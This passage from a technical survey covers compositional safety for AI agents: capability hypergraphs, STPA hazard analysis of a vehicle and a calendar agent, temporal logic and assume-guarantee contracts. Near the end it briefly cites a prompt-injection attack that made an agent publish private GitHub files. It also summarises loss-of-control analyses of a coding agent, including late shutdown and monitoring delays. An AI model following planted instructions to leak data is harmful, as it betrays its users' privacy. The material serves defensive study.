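Cosimo Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional* addresses the same question for agents and their tools. Spera represents each capability as a vertex, or point, and each rule as an arrow from a set of capabilities to the capabilities they make available. A rule fires only when every capability it starts from is present. This structure is a directed hypergraph, a graph in which an arrow can start from several points at once.

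The closure of a set X, written cl(X), contains everything that X eventually makes available. We compute it by starting with X and repeatedly adding the results of every rule whose preconditions are present, until nothing new appears. In this model, an agent never loses a capability.

Spera illustrates this with a travel booking that involves twelve capabilities. Understanding the customer's request lets an agent search for flights, search for hotels and check visa requirements. The two searches and the customer's profile together let it find the best price, which leads to the bookings. An agent that starts with both the request and the profile reaches all twelve capabilities in five rounds. An agent that starts with only the request reaches four, including the one it started with, and an agent that starts with only the profile gains no others.

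Let F be the set of forbidden capabilities. A set of capabilities X is safe if cl(X) contains nothing from F. Spera proves that two safe sets can have an unsafe union, using an example with three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f. Only f is forbidden, and the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together yield f.

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

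For example, u₁ might be reading customer records, u₂ sending messages outside the company, and f disclosing the records to an outsider.

If every rule had a single precondition, agents that could not reach a forbidden capability alone could not reach it together. Any forbidden capability they reached would trace back, rule by rule, to one starting capability, and the agent that had it could have followed the same rules alone.

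The proof is elementary, and Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied combinations of privileges for decades. Spera's follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), reduces it to a single rule, "p₁ and p₂ imply q", in Datalog, a database query language. Rules with joint preconditions can make two safe sets unsafe together only if at least one of those rules leads to a harmful capability, so the follow-up overstates the result when it says that any system with joint preconditions will have this problem. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that exchange messages, but also shows that the safety of the whole system remains decidable under finite limits.

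### How common joint preconditions are

*Safety is Non-Compositional* measures how often real tools have joint preconditions, using 900 trajectories (recorded sequences of tool use) from two public benchmarks. It finds joint preconditions in 383 of the trajectories, or 42.6% (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate is 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

TaskBench's own labels show which tools depend on which. For ToolBench, Spera used an automatic rule to find capabilities that needed several earlier ones together and that no chain of single-precondition rules could produce. Two people also labelled 50 of the ToolBench trajectories by hand. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

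Agreement between two people does not show that the automatic rule agreed with either of them, and Spera concedes that the rule may count too many or too few joint preconditions. The same team processed both benchmarks, and results from two other benchmarks were still pending. In the follow-up, Spera attributes the same 42.6% to a twelve-capability "Telco deployment" instead of the public benchmarks.

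Even if the 42.6% figure is accurate, it measures how common joint preconditions are, not how common danger is. For example, it includes a flight booking that needs both a price and a visa check. Spera also reports that a simple workflow planner made errors in 38.2% of cases with joint preconditions when tools responded at different times. In the original study, an error meant taking a step before all its preconditions were present. The follow-up describes the same errors as pairs of safe sets whose union reaches something forbidden, which is a different and much more serious event.

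### Checking the union

Another theorem in *Safety is Non-Compositional* fails on the paper's own example. Spera claims that the number of capabilities gained is submodular, which means that adding a capability never gains an agent more after it has acquired others than before. Starting from nothing, adding u₁ or u₂ alone gains one capability, but adding both gains three, and submodularity allows at most two. In the travel booking example, the two starting capabilities gain four and one separately but twelve together, which also contradicts the claim. The proof relies on a theorem that supposedly covers every finite closure system, and both examples are finite closure systems.

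Spera uses this claim to guarantee that an agent will achieve at least 63% of the best possible total if it chooses one capability at a time and always takes the largest immediate gain. Suppose an agent may choose two capabilities. Two of the available capabilities each unlock one more, while another two unlock nothing separately but ten more together. The agent chooses the first two and ends with four capabilities, when the other pair would have given it twelve, so it achieves 33% of the best total rather than the guaranteed 63%.

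The union result still holds because it does not depend on submodularity. Spera also proves that a group of agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities include a minimal unsafe set, meaning one that becomes safe if any single capability is removed. Spera proposes listing these sets in advance and checking each new group of agents against the list.

There is a fast way to decide whether a given set is minimal in this sense, although the paper also claims that the problem is coNP-complete, which would mean that nobody knows a fast general method. The fast method is to compute the closure of the set, to confirm that it is unsafe, and then compute the closure again with each member left out in turn. A set of ten capabilities needs eleven computations, and Spera's own algorithm does each in time proportional to the size of the hypergraph. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can still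 be impractical because there may be too many. If a forbidden result needs 20 steps and either of two tools can supply each step, there are more than a million minimal unsafe sets.

Designers can check one particular group of agents without the list, by pooling the agents' capabilities and computing a single closure. The theorem rules out approving agents separately and then combining them freely, but it still allows compositional reasoning, since the pooled check uses only facts about the parts and the rules that connect them.

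Checking each agent separately can also work if the check is stricter. Spera proves that every subset of a safe set of capabilities is safe. Designers can therefore choose one large safe set in advance and admit only agents whose capabilities all lie within it. The pooled capabilities of any number of these agents also lie within that set, so they are safe. In the example, the set could include reading customer records or sending messages outside the company, but not both. This approach excludes some agents that would have done no harm alongside the other agents actually in the system, much as Canetti's test rejects some protocols that would have been secure in the system where people used them.

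Both kinds of check depend on a complete list of rules. If the list omits the rule that an agent able to read records and send messages can disclose the records, the closure will not contain the disclosure, and the unsafe union will pass. To find such rules, designers need to know which outcomes they want to prevent.

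## From unacceptable outcomes to constraints on components

Engineers use hazard analysis to identify the outcomes to prevent, ideally before they settle the design. Many older methods start from failures. Failure modes and effects analysis, for example, lists the ways each part can break and traces how each failure would affect the system. For the automated vehicle, it would list a dead detector, a crashed planner and leaking brakes. It could easily miss the case where the planner waits a second for the shared processor on a crowded street, because no part has broken.

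System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses and works down to the parts. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw a diagram of what controls what, identify how each command could be unsafe, and look for the causes.

### Losses, hazards and control

To find the losses, analysts ask what each group with a stake in the system values, and then invert the answers. Passengers, pedestrians and the driver of a lorry behind the vehicle all want to stay unhurt, so injury to any of them is a loss. For the automated vehicle, this adds a second hazard to the earlier one:

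- **Too close:** the vehicle is nearer to a stationary obstacle than the distance it needs to stop.
- **Needless braking:** the vehicle brakes hard on a clear road while another vehicle follows closely.

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts not to name individual parts when they describe a hazard. "Brake failure" is a possible cause, and an analyst who listed it as a hazard might never consider collisions in which the brakes work. They also advise against the word "unsafe", which does not specify the state to avoid, and suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards.

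Analysts invert each hazard to get a constraint, as with the vehicle's stopping distance. They can also add a constraint for when the hazard occurs anyway, such as requiring a vehicle that is too close to detect this and brake. If an obstacle appears 45 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, the vehicle cannot avoid it, but braking as specified cuts the impact speed to about 7 m/s.

The next step is to draw a control structure, a diagram of the controllers, the commands they send down and the feedback that comes back up. In the vehicle, the planner commands the brake controller, which commands the brakes, while the detector and the wheel-speed sensors send feedback to the planner. Analysts derive the necessary feedback from each controller's responsibilities. The planner decides when to brake, so it needs the distance to the obstacle, the vehicle's speed and confirmation that the brakes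 are working. Without that confirmation, it might treat an earlier command as successful when the brakes had not responded, which Leveson and Thomas describe as a common flaw.

Sometimes the diagram alone exposes a problem, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same part. A diagram of the aircraft at Überlingen would have had arrows to the crew from both air traffic control and TCAS. An arrow means only that a controller can send a command, not that the recipient will obey it.

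### Four ways a command can be unsafe

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context, or the absence of a command that the context required. Analysts check each command for four types. For the planner's brake command, they might find these:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The planner does not command braking when a stationary obstacle is within 60 m | Too close |
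| Given | The planner commands hard braking on a clear road with a lorry close behind | Needless braking |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The planner commands braking so late that the brakes act more than 1 s after the report | Too close |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The planner cancels braking while the vehicle is still moving towards the obstacle | Too close |

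The "given" type also includes commands of the wrong strength. If the planner requested a deceleration of only 3 m/s², the vehicle would need about 67 m for braking alone.

Leveson and Thomas leave the time limits "to be determined" in their example of an aircraft's automatic brakes. For the vehicle, we can calculate the limit from the stopping distance. The vehicle has 60 m in which to stop and needs 40 m for braking, so the brakes must act within the 1 s it takes to travel the other 20 m. The designers allowed 0.5 s.

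Each entry states a context, because whether a brake command is safe depends on the situation. The context has to describe the real situation, not the planner's data about it. Wrong data is a possible cause of an unsafe control action, and analysts examine causes in the next step. They also list unsafe control actions that some safeguard should catch, since the safeguard may not work, as in Tempe, where Volvo's emergency braking was switched off.

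Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". This is plausible for any one command, because either the controller failed to give it when needed, or it gave the command with the wrong context, content, timing or duration. But the claim does not extend to the lists of commands and hazards. For example, an analyst who forgot that the vehicle has a horn would not examine any unsafe uses of it.

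### From causes to constraints on the three components

In the last step, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a correct command might have no effect. In one of Leveson and Thomas's scenarios, an aircraft lands and its anti-skid function pulses the brakes. The wheel-speed signal may be accurate when it momentarily falls to zero, but the automatic brake controller wrongly treats the aircraft as stationary and does not brake.

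The same step might produce these scenarios for the automated vehicle:

- The detector does not recognise an unusual obstacle until it is 35 m away.
- The detector loses an obstacle for a tenth of a second, and the planner cancels the braking.
- The planner waits a second for the shared processor.
- The brake controller receives the command, but pressure in the brakes builds up slowly.

Designers can turn each scenario into a demand on a component. They also have to divide the 0.5 s between the planner and the brake controller. If they give 0.3 s to the planner and 0.2 s to the brake controller, the three constraints are:

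- **Detector:** it reports every stationary obstacle in the vehicle's path by the time the obstacle is 60 m away, and keeps reporting it until the vehicle stops.
- **Planner:** it commands full braking within 0.3 s of a report, and maintains the command until the vehicle stops.
- **Brake controller:** it slows the vehicle by 5 m/s² within 0.2 s of the command, and continues for as long as the command lasts.

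At 20 m/s, these constraints keep the stopping distance at 50 m. They would still prevent a collision at 22 m/s, but not at the coach's 25 m/s. None of them limits the speed, so the designers must also decide which component will do that.

The three constraints also don't prevent needless braking. A detector that always reported an obstacle would satisfy its constraint, but the vehicle would never move. The designers also need a constraint on false alarms, which will be harder to meet because a detector that reports doubtful objects sooner usually raises more of them.

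### A constraint in temporal logic

A program can check a constraint only if its terms have exact meanings. Temporal logic is a notation for statements about traces. Let r mean that the detector is reporting an obstacle, b that the planner is commanding full braking, and s that the vehicle is stationary. The planner's constraint is then:

□ (r → ◇≤0.3 (b W s))

The box □ means "at every moment of the trace", and the arrow means "if … then". The diamond ◇≤0.3 means "at some moment within the next 0.3 s". b W s means that b stays true until s becomes true, or forever if s never does. The whole formula requires that, whenever the detector reports an obstacle, the planner starts braking within 0.3 s and does not stop braking until the vehicle has stopped.

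Suppose a log records a report at 0 s and a brake command that starts at 0.2 s but stops at 1.8 s, when the vehicle is still moving. The formula is false for this trace, and a log that ends just after 1.8 s is enough to prove it. The 0.3 s deadline makes the constraint a safety property.

Writing the formula also makes it easier to see that one false report, perhaps caused by a shadow, requires the planner to stop the vehicle, even with a lorry behind. Designers could let the planner cancel braking as soon as the report disappears, but then a flickering report of a real obstacle would also cancel it. As a compromise, the planner could cancel braking only after the detector has reported a clear road for a full second. A momentary false alarm would then slow the vehicle by about 4 m/s, and the brakes would stay on if the detector lost a real obstacle for a tenth of a second.

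Designers can write similar rules for software agents. *ProbGuard* (2025) models an agent's run as a trace, a sequence of states connected by actions, and argues that formal safety constraints should be as basic to agent design as contracts and type checks are to ordinary software.

### The calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong et al., 2026) derives such rules for an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent has three tools: one lists all events with their details, one updates an event, and one sends an email. In the paper's example, the user adds an "STD treatment appointment" for noon the next day, which clashes with a work meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then sends a notification email that discloses the medical appointment to colleagues, without any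 attack or tool malfunction.

Doshi and colleagues adapt the early part of STPA to find the requirements. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other people at a meeting value timely communication, so late news of a change is also a loss. This leads to two requirements:

- Notification emails contain only the essential details of the event. They leave out private information, such as a personal reason for the change, unless the user authorises it.
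- Whenever the agent updates an event, it promptly notifies all the other attendees.

A language model can try to follow these sentences, but a program cannot verify them, because "essential", "private" and "promptly" have no exact meaning. Doshi and colleagues therefore refine them into two specifications:

- **Privacy:** the details of an event are private to people who are not attending it, and information derived from other information is at least as private as its source. An email must exclude anything private to its recipient. Users can confirm privacy labels themselves.
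- **Notification:** each update is directly followed by one email to every attendee.

The notification rule concerns the order of tool calls, so temporal logic can express it. For a meeting with one other attendee, it becomes □ (u → ○ e), where u is an update, e is an email to that person, and ○ means "at the next tool call".

A rule about order cannot express the privacy specification. An agent that sends Bob a harmless email and one that sends him the medical details make the same calls in the same order. The rule has to follow the data. Let R(x) be the set of people allowed to see an item x. One way to write the specification is:

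- If the agent derives z from x and y, then R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y), the people allowed to see both.
- The agent may send message m to person p only if p is in R(m).

Only the user may see the appointment, while both the user and Bob may see the meeting. Only the user may see a message derived from both items, so the rule blocks the email to Bob. A program can check this during a single run, although checking secrecy in general requires comparing several traces. The rule avoids that comparison by forbidding anything derived from private data, whether or not it would reveal a secret.

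This strictness is a problem even in the example. The agent chose 3 p.m. because of the medical appointment, so the new time is derived from private information. On a strict reading, the agent is not allowed to tell Bob when the meeting is unless the user first confirms that Bob may know.

The specification also leaves out part of the original requirement. If the user types "I'll be at the clinic, so move Bob", the private reason comes from the conversation, not from an event, so the rule that keeps event details from people not attending does not cover it.

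### Four tiers and a bounded check

Doshi and colleagues sort the agent's actions into four tiers so that users do not have to approve every one. They point out that people who receive too many confirmation requests get used to them and stop paying attention.

| Tier | Treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Always refuse | Private data going into an email |
| Mustlist | Require | One email to each attendee after an update |
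| Allowlist | Permit without asking | The first notification to each attendee after an update |
| Confirmation | Ask the user | Whether to include private information in an email |

One proposal is to have something independent of the agent check every tool call before it runs, since the language model might ignore its instructions. For this check, tools must provide labels that show, for example, whether data is confidential or whether a tool can write to the outside world. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools, currently makes such labels optional, and the proposal would make them compulsory.

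To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues modelled the tools, messages and labels in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser searches every trace within a fixed bound. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found traces in which private data reached an external email. With the rules and steps such as user confirmation, it found none. It also found useful traces in which the agent created an event, rescheduled it and emailed the participants without a leak, so the rules did not prevent leaks simply by forbidding everything.

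The search did not cover traces beyond its bound, which the paper does not give. A search limited to ten steps would miss a leak that needs eleven. The result also applies only to the tools in the model, and only if their labels are correct. If the calendar labels the appointment "public", the rules will let it through. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would intercept real tool calls, so they checked only a design.

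### Rules that contradict each other

The paper also suggests a more conservative policy for the calendar agent: block emails after the agent has listed the events, so that no private details can get into them. This policy contradicts the notification rule. Suppose the agent has to list the events before it can find a clash and update one:

1. The agent lists the events. From now on, it may not send any email.
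2. The agent updates the meeting with Bob.
3. The notification rule requires an email to Bob, and the conservative policy forbids it.

Each rule is reasonable and addresses one of the losses that Doshi and colleagues identified. Together, they permit only traces in which the agent never updates an event after listing the events. An agent that must list events before updating them can therefore obey both rules only by never updating any. This useless agent would pass a test that checks only whether some trace satisfies all the rules, so designers also have to check whether any permitted trace completes the task.

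Narrowing the ban to the next call after a listing would remove the contradiction, because the update would come between the listing and the email. But the appointment would still be in the text that the language model reads when it writes to Bob, so the ban would no longer protect it. Doshi and colleagues mention the better option of hiding unrelated events from the agent before it composes the email. The agent can then notify Bob without seeing the private details.

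The four tiers can also conflict. In the blocklist example, the system refuses to put private data into an email, while in the confirmation example it asks the user whether to include it. The user never gets to decide if the blocklist has priority, and the refusal is no longer automatic if confirmation does. The designers have to choose which tier comes first, as Volvo and Uber had to choose which emergency brake command the car would follow.

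### Evidence that STPA finds more

Leveson and Thomas report that many evaluations have compared STPA with fault trees, failure modes and effects analysis, and other established methods. According to them, STPA found every causal scenario that the other methods found in all of these evaluations, and many more, often involving software or no failure. They also report that STPA took much less time and money. In some cases, they add, the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found the cause.

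The last kind of test is a good one because it checks the analysis against a real accident, which the analysts cannot adjust afterwards. But the handbook does not state how many systems or analysts took part, how many scenarios each method found, or who chose the cases. It refers readers to presentations at STPA workshops. Leveson also developed the method, so the claim needs support from comparisons by people with no stake in the result.

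The reasoning behind the claim is easier to assess. Leveson and Thomas base it on the difference between reliability and safety. If the vehicle's three components each fail once in 10,000 journeys, independently, then about three journeys in 10,000 involve a failure, but that number leaves out every accident in which no component failed. Estimates for single parts can also be badly wrong. The manufacturer of one aircraft battery had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. However, one older method, hazard and operability analysis, starts from deviations from intended behavior rather than broken parts, so it might also find a brake command that comes too late.

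*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot of STPA at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found a set of defects. Google says that finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This suggests that STPA can be useful with modest effort, but the pilot did not show what the same engineers would have found with another method.

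### STPA for frontier AI

Mylius found that the companies developing the most capable AI models mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts in their safety frameworks, but described no systematic way to identify hazards. He proposed using STPA for this. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) then applied STPA to sort the ways people could lose control of an AI system, according to whether the cause lay in the controller, the sensors, the actuators or the process under control. They studied one simple control loop and left out systems with several agents and systems that modify their own training. They call it an open question whether the approach would work for artificial general intelligence.

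Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied the full method to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They defined six losses and eight hazards. One hazard is that the safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that the safeguards must always match or exceed those capabilities. Another constraint requires the company to detect any mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

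Their control structure has three controllers, the safety team, the software engineer and the agent itself, which all act directly or indirectly on the company's code. One unsafe control action is the safety team shutting down the agent after it has produced something harmful. This could happen because the warning reached the team late, or because the team recognised the danger but had to wait for approval. Both are timing problems, like the planner's late brake command. Elsewhere in the study, Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough given how fast an agent acts.

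Carlucci and colleagues call their results exploratory and have not confirmed that the hazards occur in practice. They acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They also rejected fault trees and similar methods in advance, partly because a gradual loss of control may have no identifiable triggering event. Since they did not apply those methods to the same agent, their study does not show that STPA finds more hazards.

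Analysts have begun to use language models for the repetitive parts of STPA. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates four slots for every command, one for each type of unsafe control action. The language model must fill each slot or explain why that type does not apply, so a system with 25 commands gets 100 entries. This prevents the model from skipping a type, but the tool cannot supply a command or hazard that the model left out earlier. Without safeguards, such tools can also cite safety standards that do not exist and write constraints too vague to test.

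When Tetteh and colleagues ran the tool on its own design, a pair of stronger models recovered 18 of 21 principles for sound analysis, and a weaker pair recovered 12. The scoring matches word patterns in the output, so a higher score means that a pair mentioned more of the principles, but not necessarily that it applied them well.

### Outcomes that nobody listed

All these methods produce rules only against outcomes that somebody thought of. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which draws lessons for AI from disasters such as the Challenger explosion, observes that judging whether a specification is correct depends on foreseeing every situation in which people will use the system, and that designers can easily underestimate the range of behaviours the system can reach. This is especially serious for general-purpose agents. Most of the harm a vehicle can do involves its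 movement, but an agent that writes code, sends messages and spends money can cause as many kinds of loss as the people who do those jobs.

STPA reduces the problem by describing hazards broadly. For example, "too close to a stationary obstacle" covers obstacles that no designer imagined. But a rule can become too broad to check. "The agent must not cause harm" covers every bad outcome, but no program can check whether a tool call complies with it. Designers of general-purpose agents therefore have to choose between rules that cover everything and rules that a program can enforce.

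Doshi and colleagues respond by narrowing the task, arguing that precise requirements are difficult to write for a general-purpose agent but feasible for one that only reschedules meetings. When an agent has only three tools, analysts can examine every kind of action it can take. But they still have to recognize privacy as a concern, and a company with a hundred such tasks needs a separate analysis for each. Narrowing the task also gives up the flexibility that makes general-purpose agents attractive.

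Designers can also forbid broad classes of action instead of particular outcomes. A rule that private data may never reach a tool that writes outside the company would stop the medical leak, even if nobody had thought of medical appointments. It would also stop an attack cited by Doshi and colleagues, in which planted instructions made an agent read private files on the code-hosting site GitHub and publish their contents. But the rule works only if the labels are correct, and it also blocks legitimate messages, such as a patient's email to a clinic.

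The strictest approach is to permit only listed actions. If the designers forget a useful action, the agent becomes less useful but no more dangerous. They still have to check combinations of permitted actions, as in Spera's example, and someone must maintain the list. Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents describe lists of permitted commands for coding agents but do not identify who writes and updates them. Exceptions could therefore build up without anyone reviewing the total.

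Refusing unlisted actions is also safe only where doing nothing is safe. A calendar agent that meets an unfamiliar situation can leave the meeting where it is and ask the user. A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s keeps moving while it refuses to act, so its designers must choose a default action for situations they did not foresee. Even braking, the obvious choice, is dangerous when a lorry is close behind.

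## Contracts: what each component assumes and guarantees

The hazard analysis of the automated vehicle gave each component an unconditional constraint. The detector, for example, must report every stationary obstacle by the time it is 60 m away. No supplier could guarantee that, because no detector works in every fog. Abadi and Lamport (1995) point out in *Conjoining Specifications* that no component will behave as intended if its environment is hostile enough. Their example is a digital circuit, which may produce a meaningless output if an input wire carries a voltage halfway between the levels for 0 and 1. A usable specification therefore has to state which environments it covers.

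### Satisfying and refining a contract

Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, define a contract as a pair (A, G). Both are sets of traces. A contains the traces in which the environment behaves as the component assumes, and G contains the traces that the component promises. If M is the set of traces that a component can produce, the component satisfies the contract when

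M ∩ A ⊆ G.

A component satisfies its contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. Suppose the detector's contract assumes daylight and guarantees a report at 60 m. A detector that sees 60 m by day and nothing at night satisfies this contract. If the vehicle hits something at night, the detector has still satisfied its contract, and whoever let the vehicle drive in the dark is responsible.

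This division of responsibility matters to manufacturers who buy parts from suppliers. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) argues that contracts expose hidden assumptions that companies would otherwise discover only when they assemble the parts. It cites a 2008 industry survey in which 63% of automotive integration, testing and verification tasks ran late, compared with about 30% of architecture and design tasks. The figures do not show how many of those delays came from hidden assumptions.

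Two contracts can be written differently and still accept exactly the same components. We can put them in a single standard form by replacing G with G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A contains every trace outside A. The new guarantee means "if A, then G", and a contract in this form is called saturated. The formulas below require saturated contracts.

One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Formally, (A, G) refines (A′, G′) when A ⊇ A′ and G ⊆ G′. A detector that reports obstacles at 70 m in both daylight and dusk has a contract that refines the original. A detector that reports them at 90 m, but only when the sun is high, does not, despite its longer range. Engineers can swap in a part with a refined contract without analysing the brakes again.

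*A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin, 2021) checks this theory with Coq, a program that verifies proofs. It proves that one contract refines another exactly when every component that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, and the first allows every environment that the second allows.

### Composing two contracts

Connecting two components with saturated contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) gives a system with the contract

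G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂).

The guarantee is that both components meet their individual guarantees. The assumption requires the outside world to ensure only that, if both components meet their guarantees, A₁ and A₂ both hold. This is weaker than requiring the outside world to satisfy A₁ and A₂ by itself, because each component may supply part of what the other needs. The second term weakens the assumption by adding the traces in which at least one component breaks its guarantee. Including these traces is harmless because components that satisfy their contracts never produce them.

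Benveniste and colleagues prove that if two components each satisfy their own contract, the connected pair satisfies the composed contract. The pair can produce only traces that both components allow, M₁ ∩ M₂. Since M₁ lies within G₁ and M₂ within G₂, M₁ ∩ M₂ lies within G₁ ∩ G₂.

### The contracts in the braking example

We can keep the example to two contracts by counting the planner as part of the brake controller, which then has the full 0.5 s to react. Let v be the vehicle's speed in m/s.

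| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Daylight | It reports a stationary obstacle by the time the obstacle is 60 m away |
| Brake controller | A dry road, and a report no later than the stopping distance, 0.5v + v²/10 | The vehicle stops before the obstacle |

The brake controller needs a timely report, and the detector supplies one at 60 m. The contracts fit together if the stopping distance is no longer than that:

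0.5v + v²/10 ≤ 60

v² + 5v − 600 ≤ 0

v ≤ (−5 + √2425) / 2 ≈ 22.1 m/s, or about 80 km/h.

The composition formula gives the same limit. Let r be the distance at which the detector reports the obstacle. Since r is internal to the vehicle, the final assumption should not mention it. Benveniste and colleagues eliminate such a signal by requiring the assumption to hold for every value of the signal. On a dry road in daylight at 20 m/s, the brakes need 50 m. If r is 60 m or more, both assumptions hold. If r is less than 60 m, the detector has violated its guarantee, and the second term of the formula covers the trace. The composed assumption therefore holds for every r. At the coach's 25 m/s, however, the brakes need 75 m. A report at exactly 60 m then satisfies the detector's guarantee but comes too late for the brakes, so the composed assumption fails.

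On a wet road, the components' contracts no longer ensure that the vehicle stops in time, even at 20 m/s. If the tyres allow a deceleration of only 3 m/s², the vehicle travels 10 m before the brakes act and needs another 20² / (2 × 3) = 66.7 m to stop, or 76.7 m in total. It hits the obstacle at 10 m/s, even though the detector and the brake controller have both satisfied their contracts.

The supplier could add a second contract for wet roads, which assumes a report no later than 0.5v + v²/6. A component that satisfies both contracts satisfies their conjunction, which has the assumption A₁ ∪ A₂ and the guarantee G₁ ∩ G₂. Such a component works in either environment and meets both guarantees. The vehicle could then drive at up to 22.1 m/s on dry roads and about 17.5 m/s on wet ones, provided an onboard component can detect whether the road is wet. Kastenbaum and colleagues swap the union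 and intersection in their printed definition of conjunction, but the version they checked in Coq is correct.

With only the dry-road contract, these assumptions are left over for the whole vehicle:

- It is daylight.
- The road is dry enough for a deceleration of 5 m/s².
- The vehicle travels at no more than 22.1 m/s.
- The obstacle is stationary and already in the vehicle's path when it is 60 m away.
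- Nothing delays the reports or overrides the brakes.

The speed limit is the main gain, since none of the constraints from the hazard analysis contained one. The last two assumptions are not in the table. A box that falls off a lorry 30 m ahead violates the first of them, and a shared processor could violate the second when the street is crowded. Someone has to be responsible for each item on the list, for example by fitting a speed limiter or forbidding the vehicle to drive at night.

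### Parts that rely on each other

In the braking example, the brake controller depends on the detector but not the other way round, whereas real components often depend on each other. For example, the detector might be accurate only as long as the vehicle has never braked harder than 5 m/s², because harder braking tips the camera towards the road. The brake controller might keep below 5 m/s² only as long as no report has come late. Concluding from this that both guarantees always hold would be circular, because each depends on the other.

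Abadi and Lamport use an example to show when such reasoning works. It has two processes and two variables, c and d, which both start at 0. In one version, the processes act at the same time. At every step, the first sets c to the previous value of d, and the second sets d to the previous value of c.

First take the safety properties "c is always 0" and "d is always 0". Each process guarantees its own property if the other property holds. The conclusion that both hold is correct, and we can prove it by induction over time. The proof needs contracts of a particular form, in which each guarantee must hold for at least one step longer than the assumption:

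1. At the start, c and d are both 0.
2. Suppose both have been 0 up to step n. The first process's contract then keeps c at 0 through step n + 1, and the second process's contract does the same for d.
3. Both variables are therefore 0 at every step.

If either variable ever changed, the process that made the first change would have broken its guarantee while its assumption still held. Misra and Chandy used this kind of argument in 1981 for processes that exchange messages.

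With the liveness properties "c is eventually 1" and "d is eventually 1", each process again guarantees its own property if the other property holds, because it copies the other variable. But both variables stay at 0 forever, so neither property is true. No step is the first violation, because each variable could still become 1 later.

The same thing could happen in the vehicle. Suppose the detector confirms an obstacle only after the vehicle has slowed enough for a clear image, and the planner slows the vehicle only after the detector has confirmed the obstacle. Each will eventually act if the other does, but neither acts first, so the vehicle drives into the obstacle at full speed.

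The problem becomes visible when the guarantees have deadlines, such as "c has been 1 by step 10" and "d has been 1 by step 10". These are safety properties, and neither can be broken before step 10. The first process's contract now requires it to meet its deadline if the second has not missed its own by step 9. But d can still be 0 at step 9, in which case c is 0 at step 10. The first process therefore fails its contract, which an engineer can discover by checking that process alone.

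The "one step longer" rule is necessary even for safety properties. Abadi and Lamport had earlier written such specifications as plain implications, "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee", but found that a component can satisfy the implication even if it breaks its guarantee first, as long as its environment breaks the assumption later. Suppose c and d both change from 0 to 1 at the same moment. "If d is always 0, then c is always 0" is true because d is not always 0. The reverse implication is also true, even though both safety properties have failed.

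Saturated contracts are plain implications of this kind, so they need the same care. For these two processes, the composition formula gives the assumption "c is always 0 or d is always 0". This correctly leaves the trace in which both fail to be ruled out separately, and the step-by-step argument does so.

*On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* shows that several rules for circular reasoning, although they never prove anything false, cannot prove some true statements about simple systems. Most of these statements concern liveness. A system may therefore be correct even if an engineer cannot find a proof from its components' contracts.

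### The weakest assumption

Contracts are also hard to match in practice. Rushby observes that components intended for general use are usually developed in ignorance of each other, so it would take luck or "unusual prescience" for their assumptions and guarantees to fit together. For example, the brake supplier might assume reports at 80 m to be safe, while the detector supplier guarantees 60 m. The two parts would work together at 20 m/s, but their contracts would not show it.

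Rushby describes Shankar's approach of designing a component for an idealised environment and later showing that the real neighbour refines that environment. Another approach he describes is to calculate the weakest assumption, the least demanding condition under which the component can still deliver its guarantee. For the brake controller on a dry road, the condition is that the detector reports by the time the remaining distance is 0.5v + v²/10. The supplier can work this out from the brakes alone, and every detector that is good enough meets it.

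If a component is already a complete state machine, a learning algorithm can compute its weakest assumption automatically. For designs at an earlier stage, Rushby proposes that an engineer find the assumptions using a model checker, a program that searches for traces in which a claim fails. The engineer starts with no assumptions and adds one to exclude each failure the program finds, until the program can prove the claim. Rushby notes that this is closely related to hazard analysis, since each assumption is the negation of a hazard.

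### The self-checking pair

Rushby demonstrates the loop on a self-checking pair, a common protection against random hardware faults. A distributor sends an input x to two identical processors, which both compute f(x). A checker compares the results and passes one on if they agree. If they differ, it raises a fault flag and the pair shuts down. The claim to verify is that the output is correct whenever the flag is down. For the analysis, Rushby treats the checker as perfect and adds an ideal processor, which never fails, to supply the correct answer.

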